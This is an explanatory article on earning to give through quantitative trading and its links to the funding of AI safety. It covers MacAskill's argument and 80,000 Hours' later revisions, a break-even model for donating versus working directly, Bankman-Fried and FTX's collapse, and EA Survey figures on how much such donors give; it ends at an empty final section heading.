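# Quantitative finance, earning to give and the funding of AI safety

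## Earning to give, trading firms and the funders of AI safety

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid job mainly to donate much of the pay. From about 2012, members of two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, took up the idea, and some went to work for trading firms such as Jane Street in New York. Part of their giving went to AI safety, which covers research, policy work and training meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. One of these traders, Sam Bankman-Fried, left Jane Street and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was among the field's larger funders for most of 2022, until FTX collapsed that November.

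His story makes it easy to confuse three sources of money. Salaried traders give out of their pay. FTX's money came from a company whose founder was later convicted of fraud. The largest sums in AI safety came from fortunes made in technology companies, above all Facebook.

### Effective altruism, the rationalists and AI risk

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and time. An AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026 traces the movement back to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. If he is right, it matters a great deal which charity gets the money. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much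 good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can to persuade people to give at least a tenth of their income. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had left finance a few years before others in the movement began to recommend working in it.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members study how to reason well, with a focus on probability and common errors of judgement. Yudkowsky had been warning since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, so AI risk was a rationalist concern from the beginning. Many effective altruists came to share this concern later, by comparing causes. The two groups share many members and the habit of putting probabilities on uncertain claims.

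Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder of AI safety, compares problems by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). Few problems rank above human extinction on importance. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, would put the figure far higher. On neglectedness, Coefficient Giving argues that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety, because a company soon gains the rewards of a more capable system, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on others.

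Tractability is the weakest part of the case for funding AI safety. Nobody can observe how much a research grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates help less here than they do for causes such as lead poisoning. Its staff rely instead on intermediate goals and qualitative judgement. The high ranking of AI risk therefore depends on a probability that people have to estimate without a track record, and those who put it near zero can accept the rest of the reasoning and still fund malaria work. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports effective altruism, told AFP that global catastrophic risk is the most controversial of the movement's three big causes, which also include global poverty and farmed animals. Many in the Trump administration think the fears about AI are unfounded.

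Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP that a movement that relies on data is easier to sell to people who, like traders, make decisions based on data.

### Earning to give and the 10% Pledge

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, did most to spread the idea. According to its *Earning to give*, people earn to give when they take a higher-paying job than they otherwise would, believe the job is morally neutral or better, and donate a large fraction of the extra money, typically 20–50% of their total salary, to highly effective organisations that are short of funds.

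The strict definition of earning to give depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which is easy to overlook. Someone who always meant to be a trader and gives away 30% of their income is generous, but they are earning to give only if the donations were a reason for taking or keeping the better-paid job. Outsiders who can see the donations still have to ask about the motive.

People in any career can take the 10% Pledge. Under the terms in Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge*, a person publicly commits to give at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to whichever organisations they believe can use it most effectively to improve the lives of others. By August 2026, 11,153 people had taken it, and 22 had taken the Further Pledge, under which a person sets an allowance and gives away everything above it. Pledgers choose their own causes and charities, so the number of pledgers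 doesn't measure support for AI safety.

### How a proprietary trading firm makes money

A proprietary trading firm trades in financial markets with its own capital, while a hedge fund mainly invests other people's money and charges them fees. A small group of traders and technologists started Jane Street in 2000. In October 2025 it had more than 2,600 employees and traded on more than 200 venues in 45 countries. Besides trading for itself, it executes trades for clients.

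Much of this business is market making, in which the firm offers to buy and sell the same security at any moment, at slightly different prices. If it offers to buy a share at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, every share it buys from one customer and sells to another brings in two cents. Customers pay this to trade at once instead of waiting for somebody who wants the opposite trade, a service traders call liquidity.

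The danger lies in the customer who knows more than the firm. Let *s* be half the gap between the two prices, *p* the proportion of customers who know that the price is about to move, and *d* the size of the move. The firm earns *s* on a trade with an ordinary customer and loses *d* − *s* on a trade with an informed one. Its expected profit per share is then

(1 − *p*)*s* − *p*(*d* − *s*) = *s* − *pd*.

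With *s* at one cent and *d* at ten cents, the firm breaks even when one customer in ten is informed and makes half a cent a share when one in twenty is. Firms earn these small margins on very large volumes. A rival with a slightly better estimate of the true price can quote a narrower gap and win the ordinary customers, leaving slower firms to trade with the informed ones.

Arbitrage means buying something at one price and selling the same thing, or a close equivalent, at a higher price elsewhere. A standard example involves exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on a stock exchange and represent portions of a basket of other securities. If a fund share sells for $50.05 while its portion of the basket costs $50.00, a firm with the right to deal with the fund's issuer can buy the securities, swap them for new fund shares and sell those, keeping five cents a share minus its costs. These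 trades push the two prices back together, so the opportunity soon disappears. Pure cases like this are rare. More often a firm bets that two prices that usually move together will do so again, and it can lose money if they don't.

### Who works there, and how they are paid

Trading firms can pay so well because their profit per employee can be very large. Once a firm has a good pricing method and the software to apply it, it can trade ten times as much without employing ten times as many people. With no outside investors to share the profits, owners and staff can divide them. Firms also have a reason to pay well, since much of their advantage is in their employees' heads and a good trader who leaves may strengthen a competitor.

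Firms also compete for a small pool of recruits, many of whom technology companies want too. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give in quantitative trading* suggests that students judge their fit by whether they could finish in the top half of the class in mathematics, theoretical physics or computer science at one of the top 30 universities, and it counts a liking for poker or strategy games as a good sign. The review, last revised in March 2023, put starting pay at roughly $100,000 to $300,000 a year, with far more for those who do well at the best firms, and warned that regulation or competition could make the business unprofitable.

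Most of a successful trader's pay is a bonus, which the firm sets each year based on its profits and the trader's results, so its wage bill falls in a bad year. Traders can give away what remains after tax almost at once, though some firms hold back part of the bonus for a time. Partners own part of the firm and receive a share of its profits, but they also bear losses and usually have to leave much of their wealth in the firm as trading capital. A partner may therefore be many times richer than an employee without having many times as much to donate in a given year. Founders of young companies can have even less to donate relative to their wealth, because their fortunes, like Bankman-Fried's, are mostly estimates of what their shares would sell for.

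Knowing that someone works in quantitative finance gives little indication of how much they could give away, because pay varies by role. In a trading firm, traders develop and oversee the strategies, while engineers build the systems that collect data, carry out trades and track results. According to 80,000 Hours, engineers typically earn less than traders, but their earnings are steadier. A "quant" at an investment bank usually supplies analysis to the staff who make the key decisions, in a job that is more secure but much less well paid.

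### From donor to grantee

A trader who wants to support AI safety can give directly to a research group, but many donors give to a fund, whose staff or advisers judge applications and make grants. Lowe Lundin, who runs one, argues for this approach in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). He says that fund managers see thousands of applications, follow the results of earlier grants and spread the legal and administrative costs, while a lone donor tends to find organisations that are already visible and need the money least. Lundin was raising money when he wrote this. He also acknowledges that some well-connected donors may do better on their own. Traders with friends in AI safety research may be among them.

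The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a path with several more steps. The money was Jaan Tallinn's. Twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, each estimated a marginal utility function for the applicants, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, a project's first $100,000 may keep it alive, while its tenth $100,000 may add little. Tallinn set similar functions for how far he would defer to each recommender. Software combined the two sets of judgements and simulated ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result.

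The round's recommendations included $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a training programme. The receiving charity was Ashgro, Inc., a fiscal sponsor that holds and administers grants for projects that are not themselves registered charities. Of the $200,000, $110,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. Nearly $10 million of the round's $34.33 million in recommendations depended on matching in this way, so the total can overstate what grantees eventually receive.

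Some funders regrant, giving other people a budget from which to make grants on their behalf. Funders also support one another. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, has acknowledged that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported it and that the two shared some staff. Adding up the published grants of both risks counting the same money twice.

### The four main funders in this history

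Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune helping to build Skype.

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from individuals, with help from Open Philanthropy, and specialised in small, early grants, often to single researchers.

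The FTX Future Fund supported long-term causes, including AI safety, with money that came primarily from Bankman-Fried. Its launch announcement, FTX Future Fund (2022), also lists major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh.

Of these, only the Long-Term Future Fund was set up to collect gifts from people on a salary. Lundin puts its grants over nine years at just under $35 million, about the size of Tallinn's 2025 round alone. Traders also gave elsewhere, but their gifts are much harder to trace than the grants a foundation publishes.

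### Timeline, 2012–2026

- **2012.** Ord and MacAskill set up the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford as an umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. At about this time Bankman-Fried, aged 20, decides to earn to give.
- **2015.** Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety.
- **2017.** Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell in June. The Long-Term Future Fund starts. Bankman-Fried leaves Jane Street and founds Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm.
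- **2019.** Bankman-Fried and Wang found FTX.
- **2021.** Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues found the AI company Anthropic, in which Bankman-Fried becomes an early investor.
- **February 2022.** The FTX Future Fund opens.
- **November 2022.** FTX files for bankruptcy. The Future Fund, which by the estimate in EA Forum's *Future Fund* had made grants worth around $100 million, shuts down.
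- **November 2023.** A New York jury convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud.
- **2024.** A judge sentences him to 25 years in prison. The FTX bankruptcy estate sells its Anthropic shares.
- **August 2025.** The 10% Pledge passes 10,000 signatories, as Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) reports.
- **18 November 2025.** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **11 August 2026.** The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announce its closure. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) they assign up to three-quarters of the balance to projects that they will help to choose and the rest to its successor, Lundin's Transformative AI Fund.
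- **Autumn 2026.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to announce the results of a new round, which it expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Anthropic plans to list its shares on the stock market before the end of the year, and grantmakers are preparing for large donations from its staff.

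## The argument for earning to give and how its advocates revised it

In 2013 MacAskill argued for earning to give to both general readers and philosophers. He told general readers about a student who had found the argument convincing and was now working at Jane Street and giving away half his income. His paper for philosophers, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), went online in June 2013 before appearing in print. It claims that somebody else would do your charity job almost as well, and that a morally doubtful job can be a good way to raise money. 80,000 Hours later retreated from both claims.

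### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and donate two-thirds of it, which would also leave her $50,000 to live on. He gives four reasons why she would do far more good in the better-paid job.

The simplest argument for earning to give rests on the pay gap. A donor's $100,000 a year would pay for someone to do the charity job she would otherwise have taken, and for a second charity worker.

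Sophie can also choose where the money goes, and charities differ enormously in how much they achieve. MacAskill cites the Disease Control Priorities Project, which found that the best health programmes in the developing world do 60 times as much good for the same money as the median one. A donor can fund one of the best charities immediately, while a charity worker may never get a job at one. For general readers, he compared the cost of training a guide dog for one person, about $40,000, with the cost of curing someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, at under $25.

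Donors can also switch causes more easily. Over a 30-year career, Sophie should expect new evidence and arguments to change her mind about which cause matters most. If she moves from poverty to climate change, she only has to send her donations somewhere else, while a charity worker making the same switch may have to start a new career.

MacAskill's last reason is replaceability. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turns hers down, someone else will do it. Suppose she would save ten lives a week and the next candidate nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with her and without her, is then one life a week. Someone would replace her in the well-paid job as well, but that person would probably give away very little, so nearly all of her donations count towards her counterfactual impact.

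He multiplies these effects together. His cautious guess is that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she did in that job would have happened anyway. Her donations would then make 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or 40, times the difference her work there would have made.

Most of the 40 comes from the factor of ten, which compares a donor who chooses carefully with a worker who doesn't. If Sophie could get a job at one of the charities she would otherwise fund, that factor disappears and the estimate falls to four. The remaining four depends on many able people waiting for charity jobs, so that Sophie is easy to replace and her money puts more people to work. If few are waiting, the charity struggles to fill her post and may struggle to spend her donation too.

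### When to donate and when to join

A field has a funding constraint if lack of money holds it back more than lack of suitable people, and a talent constraint if the opposite is true. An example shows how much depends on which constraint applies. 80,000 Hours puts the expected earnings of a quantitative trader at a good firm at around $1 million a year, averaged over a career. A trader who earns this and gives away half donates *D* = $500,000 a year. The remaining figures are invented. One more AI safety worker costs *c* = $250,000 a year, and the trader would be *r* times as productive in the field as this marginal hire, the last person its organisations would take on with the money they have.

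Suppose first that money is scarce. Donating adds *D*/*c* = 2 workers. If the trader joins the field instead, they take up a salary that would have gone to the marginal hire, so the field gains *r* − 1. The two choices are equally good when *r* − 1 = *D*/*c*, which means

*r* = 1 + *D*/*c* = 3.

A trader who would be less than three times as productive as the marginal hire should stay in trading and donate. In MacAskill's example, Sophie would save ten lives and her replacement would save nine, so *r*, the ratio of their productivity, is only about 1.1 and earning to give is clearly the better choice.

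If suitable people are scarce and the field already has more money than it can use, hiring the trader displaces nobody, because the money for their salary would otherwise go unspent. Joining therefore adds the full *r*, while donating adds almost nothing. Even a trader half as productive as the usual recruit should join, provided they can do the work.

Most fields lie somewhere between. Let *f* be the fraction of extra money that organisations turn into extra workers. Joining adds *r* − *f*, donating adds *fD*/*c*, and the break-even is *r* = *f*(1 + *D*/*c*). The table shows how productive the trader has to be, compared with the marginal hire, before joining does more good than donating.

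| Fraction of extra money that becomes extra workers | Trader gives $100,000 | Trader gives $500,000 | Trader gives $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Half | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A tenth | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A trader who gives $2 million a year has a good reason to keep trading unless the field has almost no way to spend the money. For one who gives $100,000, a modest talent for the work is enough reason to join the field instead.

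Traders are badly placed to know either *r* or *f*. 80,000 Hours suggests they ask organisations whether they would rather have a donation of, for example, $30,000 a year or have the trader on staff. The answer reflects both numbers, though only for that organisation and that year. The same guide compares Jeff Kaufman, a Google engineer who earned $250,000 and gave away half, with a charity chief executive on $65,000. His donations would have paid almost two such salaries, which puts his break-even at about 2.9. But 80,000 Hours warns that there may have been no good chief executives who needed the money. In 2022 Kaufman left Google for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics, and he now expects to do most of his good through that work.

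Salaries also leave out the people who start organisations. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether money had stopped being the limit for effective altruism. Bankman-Fried thought people exaggerated this, since he could see ways to spend billions a year extremely well. He said that people who would start a project and take responsibility for its success were among the scarcest things, and that someone had to bring founder, staff, idea and money together at one time. He had a stake in the answer, since his own fund opened less than two months later. Still, if he was right, a trader with a gift for founding organisations could have an *r* far above three, because a new organisation gives other donors something new to fund.

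### What 80,000 Hours took back in 2015

80,000 Hours (2015) published a correction in July 2015. An employee had asked four staff members, apparently including himself, what proportion of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. The organisation admitted that it had once believed the proportion was large and had used the idea heavily to market itself.

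Most of its reasons imply that *f* had fallen. Effective altruist organisations reported that they were shorter of people than of money. A few donors in high-paying jobs could each already cover several salaries. Good Ventures aimed to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Work on the safe development of AI, extremely obscure a couple of years earlier, now had millions of dollars from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Another reason was that some altruists enjoy only well-paid work and are suited to earning to give, so anyone who would be happy in any career should look at the jobs those altruists won't take.

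The evidence for the new figure was thin, consisting of what the post itself called a straw poll and organisations' own accounts of what they lacked. In a later informal survey, such organisations said they were, on average, only slightly shorter of people than of money, and some effective altruists thought that at least half the movement should earn to give. The post said that anyone who thinks cash transfers to the very poor are among the best uses of money should favour a higher proportion earning to give, since cash transfers can absorb almost any sum. It also warned that a small field such as AI safety might learn to absorb much more money, so the talent constraint could be temporary.

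The organisation also withdrew part of the replaceability argument that month. According to 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), people had used it to conclude that their direct work made no difference. An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody else at that salary, or may have to settle for someone much worse. If it does hire the runner-up, that person is no longer free to do good elsewhere. Replaceability still makes a worker's true impact smaller than it looks, but nobody knows by how much, and half of a large effect is still large. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes saying that direct impact was typically close to zero. It feared that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

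The revised argument kept the claim that donations are hard to replace, because few people give away 30% of their income. The donor is hard to replace, but another funder might have paid for the same project. If a trader funds a project that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded, the trader has in effect given Open Philanthropy the money, and the gain is whatever its staff do with it. A trader who wants to make a difference therefore has to find projects that large funders miss, or fund projects sooner than those funders would.

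80,000 Hours now says that earning to give is not typically the best way to have an impact, and treats it as a baseline. It advises readers to work out how much they could donate from the best-paid harmless job in which they would thrive, then see whether another career would have more impact. It rates quantitative trading as "sometimes recommended". In its view, people well suited to one of its priority careers should choose trading only if they could earn much more there, which it thinks an exceptional trader might. It also suggests that traders can be "angel donors" who pay for promising projects before large funders are ready to. That role may matter more now, because 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports in 2026 that funders have more money than their staff can give away. 80,000 Hours gets most of its own money from the largest of these funders.

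### The case for taking large risks

Most people are right to be cautious with their own money, since a second house improves a life much less than the first, but donors have less reason to be. In 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), a software engineer at Google wonders whether to leave and found a company. Economists who studied venture-backed American startups found that two-thirds of founding teams ended up with shares worth less than $1 million, and that about half of all the founders' wealth came from the top 2% of companies. The average was $9.2 million per team, but someone with ordinary caution about their own money would value that gamble at about the same as a certain $0.6 million to $2 million.

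A donor can judge a risky venture almost entirely by its average return. If $1,000 vaccinates some number of children, $10,000 vaccinates about ten times as many, so a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000 is worth roughly as much as a certain $1,000. An altruistic founder can live modestly if the company fails and give away most of the fortune if it succeeds. The article adds that this reasoning holds only if the donations are not so large, relative to the cause, that they use up the best opportunities.

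In 2022 Bankman-Fried argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a billionaire was far from that limit. He estimated that a donor would need at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good things to fund, so altruists should aim aggressively for enormous successes. His host, Rob Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a person spending on themselves, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people who try to help the world will probably be over-represented among the most successful people, and maybe also among the least successful. Because the public hears much more about the successes, the strategy looks safer than it is.

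### Double or nothing

Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) records that Cowen had already asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk to social welfare. Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing Bankman-Fried in March 2024, called him a man willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continued.

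Each round of the game multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22 times the original stake. The chance of still having anything by then is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12%, or one in 840. All of the expected value comes from that one case, in which the player holds 1,024 times the stake. Because another round always raises the expected value by 2%, a player who cares only about expected value never stops and is certain to lose everything eventually.

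Gamblers and traders have a standard reply, the Kelly rule, under which a player stakes only a fraction of their money on each round and chooses the fraction that makes it grow fastest in the long run. With a probability *p* of winning an even-money bet and a stake of *x*, the average growth rate per round is

*p* ln(1 + *x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*),

which is highest at *x* = 2*p* − 1. At 51% the best stake is therefore 2% of what the player has. Growth is slow, about 0.02% a round, and the money takes some 3,500 rounds to double. But the player is never wiped out, while anyone who stakes everything has a growth rate of minus infinity.

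The rule doesn't refute someone like Bankman-Fried on his own terms, because maximising growth in this way treats every doubling of money as equally valuable. If the second $10 billion did as much good as the first, a donor should maximise the average outcome instead of the growth rate. Whether to take a bet depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls, which depends on how much of a field's money comes from the gambler. Suppose that each doubling of a field's total funding does the same amount of good. A donor who supplies 1% of that funding and stakes all of it at even money should accept odds of just over 50%. A donor who supplies 4% needs 51%, one who supplies 10% needs 52.5%, and one who supplies half needs 63%. Cowen's odds are therefore good enough for a salaried trader who gives to AI safety, but not for anyone who pays for much of it. Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the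 largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Bankman-Fried could have answered that his money might also go to much bigger causes, such as global health, where even $10 billion is a small share, but that answer doesn't apply to money a donor has set aside for a small field.

Small donors also face the problem if they all make the same bet. Suppose 100 traders each stake $1 million on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. If their bets are independent, the field can expect about $102 million, and the total will usually fall within about $10 million of that. If they all bet on the same coin, the field gets $200 million or nothing. Effective altruist donors tend to know each other and often work in the same few industries, so their fortunes can easily rise and fall together.

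A failed gamble can lose more than the gambler's own money, because a company can fail while holding other people's. Many moral theories include side-constraints, which are rules to be kept even when breaking them would raise the expected total, such as rules against fraud or against gambling with other people's property. In Cowen's game, the player stakes the lives of everyone on Earth without their consent. 80,000 Hours now tells people in high-earning careers to avoid anything that seems clearly wrong by common-sense standards, even if it might help them donate more. Someone who counts only consequences also has reason to keep such rules. As 80,000 Hours notes, the collapse of FTX hurt depositors and may also have damaged the reputation of the causes that Bankman-Fried supported.

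### Harm, integrity and drift

MacAskill's original paper was more permissive. Besides the case for Sophie, he defended what he called the Strong Claim, that it is often better to give from a lucrative job to which people have serious moral objections than from a harmless one that pays less. His examples were petrochemical engineering and speculation on wheat, which can make prices swing and hurt the world's poor. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as drug dealing, partly because they might discredit earning to give.

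MacAskill defended the Strong Claim by appeal to replaceability. If Sophie refuses the petrochemical job, someone else will take it and produce the same carbon dioxide, so taking it makes nobody worse off and the people she helps better off. Commodity trading is harder to defend, because she would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. For this case he relied on the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it, and added that the good must greatly exceed the harm. He accepted that it would be wrong to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101. His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

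Schindler, however, was rescuing people from the regime he worked for. A trader who harms wheat buyers and then funds AI safety is helping different people, and those who pay more for bread could fairly ask why they should bear the cost. By 2015, 80,000 Hours no longer accepted replaceability as an excuse for doing harm. It gave the example of a victim whom a hitman is about to shoot, and argued that it would still be wrong to shoot the victim first. Its current definition of earning to give requires a job that the person believes is neutral or better, which rules out the Strong Claim. Its advice now resembles that of John Wesley, the eighteenth-century founder of Methodism, who told his followers to gain all they could without hurting their neighbour.

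Much therefore depends on whether trading does harm. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog quotes a writer who claims more than three decades on Wall Street and says the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate more than they ever made to undo the damage. Jane Street's main business is different. 80,000 Hours' *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)* reports a brief review of the economics. The main concern was that there may be more trading than markets need to find accurate prices. In that case extra traders only take money from one another, as in poker, and a trader who donates the winnings does good on balance. The review also found benefits, since traders who make investments easy to sell lower the cost of raising capital, and computers free human traders for other work. The conclusions about high-frequency trading were less certain,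 because it might add risks to the whole financial system of the kind seen in the 2010 "Flash Crash". 80,000 Hours advised against any style of trading that added such risks.

The comparison with poker is too favorable to trading in one respect, because many of those on the other side of a trade are pension funds and ordinary savers who never chose to play. They gain if they get a better price than they would have without the firm, but may gain nothing if the firm profits only by reacting a little faster than its rivals. A general judgment about finance does not show which of these a given job involves, and a new recruit can hardly tell from outside.

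Earning to give might require people to betray their own values even if they do no harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist opposed to chemical weapons, who hears that if he refuses a job making them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse anyway. MacAskill replies that many young people have no deep objection to finance, and that others have misunderstood their own values. He argues that a campaigner who cares about the climate should welcome an oil company's salary if she can use it to cut emissions, and he points to Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx. This reply works for people whose commitments concern only results, but it doesn't answer George's objection, which is to making the weapons himself, whatever the overall result.

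A more practical worry is that people change. MacAskill concedes that donors may burn out, or adopt the values of rich colleagues and keep the money. He recommends making friends with similar aims, making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or even signing a legally binding deed. He also suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two, since moving from there to a charity is easier than one might think. 80,000 Hours says it has seen many people stick to their plans over ten years, but this impression is probably too favorable, because people who stop giving have less reason to stay in touch with a careers charity. 80,000 Hours worries more about those who become very rich, since they may be tempted to act badly to protect their fortune. It advises them to find advisers who will challenge them, accept formal checks on their power and decide early how to share out the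 money, ideally leaving some of the decisions to others.

Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic who wrote *The Price of Humanity*, objects to the whole idea. She told the Associated Press that earning to give excuses any profitable activity so long as the right people, with the right formulas, hand out the proceeds. In her view, it strengthens economic relationships that may cause the very problems charities exist to solve. This is unfair to today's advice, which rules out harmful jobs, and is closer to describing the Strong Claim of 2013. But Schiller's objection also covers jobs that nobody would call harmful individually, and the replies to that part of it are weaker. 80,000 Hours says that a person who gives away half their income signals dissatisfaction with the present system. MacAskill admits that his argument works only because the world is so unequal, with the richest tenth holding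 85% of the wealth, and says he wants a world where the argument no longer works. He doesn't show that donors like Sophie would bring that world about.

Peter Singer, whose argument about the drowning child helped to start the movement, partly agrees with Schiller. He told the same news agency that capitalism needs reform to be morally defensible. As a remedy, he is promoting Profit for Good, an initiative he co-founded in 2025 that asks companies to donate at least 10% of their net profits.

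## Surveys and personal accounts of careers in trading

The argument for donating from a trading job is strongest for someone who earns about $1 million a year and gives away half. Few survey respondents who say they earn to give come near that. Most have ordinary professional salaries and give a few thousand dollars a year or less. A handful, some of them traders, give most of the money, so the survey totals depend on whether those few people respond.

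### How many people earn to give

Most of the counts come from the EA Survey, an online questionnaire about the effective altruism movement that volunteers began in 2014 and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs. The figures below up to 2020 are from Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, and the next is from *EA Survey 2022*.

| Survey | Respondents | Earning to give | What the question covered |
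|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,362 | 21.7% | Career plan |
| 2017 | 1,845 | 22.0% | Career plan |
| 2018 | 2,599 | 30.3% | Planned career, four options |
| 2019 | 2,509 | 28.3% | Best guess at planned career or careers, nine options |
| 2020 | 2,056 | 15.1% | Current career, eleven options |
| 2022 | 3,567 | 10.2% | Main strategy for having an impact |
| 2024 | 2,078 | 15% | Main strategy for having an impact |

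The survey question changed repeatedly, which makes most comparisons between years unreliable. A student who hoped to become a trader could choose earning to give in 2019 but had no such career to report in 2020. Among non-students, who mostly had careers already, the share choosing earning to give fell from 38.0% in 2017 to 23.2% in 2020. This fits with 80,000 Hours' move away from the idea in 2015, although the new wording may explain part of the fall.

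The 2022 and 2024 surveys used the same question, and the share of respondents earning to give rose by half. But far fewer people answered in 2024, so the number earning to give in the sample fell from about 365 to about 312, calculated by multiplying each year's share by its number of respondents.

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, and people choose whether to take the survey. Earlier estimates suggest that about 40% of the most engaged members and about 20% of Giving What We Can members complete it. People who earn to give are probably under-represented because they tend to be less involved in the movement. In 2024, 21.4% of the less engaged respondents relied on earning to give, compared with 9.8% of the highly engaged. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern among non-students in the 2019 survey, where 48% of the moderately engaged and 25% of the highly engaged were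 earning to give.

A larger problem is that "earning to give" covers any job, not only trading. In one of these surveys the median non-student who chose it earned $70,000 and gave $3,000, and only 37% earned more than $100,000, so few of them can have been traders at good firms. The surveys of LessWrong readers add little. In 2013, 470 respondents called themselves effective altruists, and on average they gave 3.5% of their income.

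### What they gave

In the donations section of the 2017 survey, Thomas counted 405 people whose career plan was earning to give. They reported giving $4.2 million in 2015 and $5.7 million in 2016, over half of all the donations respondents reported in each year. Their average donation in 2016 was $14,000, but the median for the non-students among them was $799, lower than for non-students in general.

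Timing partly explains this. Non-students earning to give who thought it better to act now gave a median of $4,510, compared with $712 for those who preferred to invest and act later. Many respondents had also joined the movement only recently, and some hadn't heard of it in the years for which they reported their donations. In the 2020 survey, the median person earning to give reported donating $2,000, or 4.6% of income. About 30% gave at least a tenth of their income, and 13% gave nothing. Those who had joined by 2014 gave around $20,000, about a fifth of their income.

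The highest earners affect total donations much more than other donors do. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reported donating $10.7 million in 2019, and six people with incomes of $1 million or more gave 35% of it. The previous year's total was $16.1 million. With so few large donors, the loss of one or two respondents could explain much of the fall.

80,000 Hours' *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* (2014) used a different method, which avoids some of the self-selection. Staff listed 39 people who had changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and were pursuing earning to give. They drew ten at random and asked each how much they had given in the past three years and expected to give in the next three. One had given nothing, five had given between £169 and £1,620, two had given £5,750 and £7,500, and one had given £40,625. The tenth, who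 worked for a proprietary trading firm, had given £196,875, or 77% of the total. The other nine averaged about £2,100 a year.

Some of the ten were still students, so small sums were unsurprising. The forecasts depended even more on the trader, who expected to give £937,500 of the £1.08 million that the ten planned to give over the next three years. Staff believed that about four of the 39 had earnings prospects like his. They guessed that the whole group had given £300,000 over the previous three years and would give £2 million over the next three, with an 80% chance that the future total would be between £500,000 and £4 million. They thought the forecasts were more likely to be too high than too low, as respondents might overestimate their future pay or want to please 80,000 Hours. The study's summary puts the ten donors' past giving at £210,000, but their individual answers add up to £254,741.

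80,000 Hours was also one of the main recipients, having received about £100,000 from the 39 over the three years, roughly a third of their estimated total donations. An organisation partly funded by people it advises to earn to give has a reason to judge that advice favourably, although 80,000 Hours did report the low median.

### An estimate for traders

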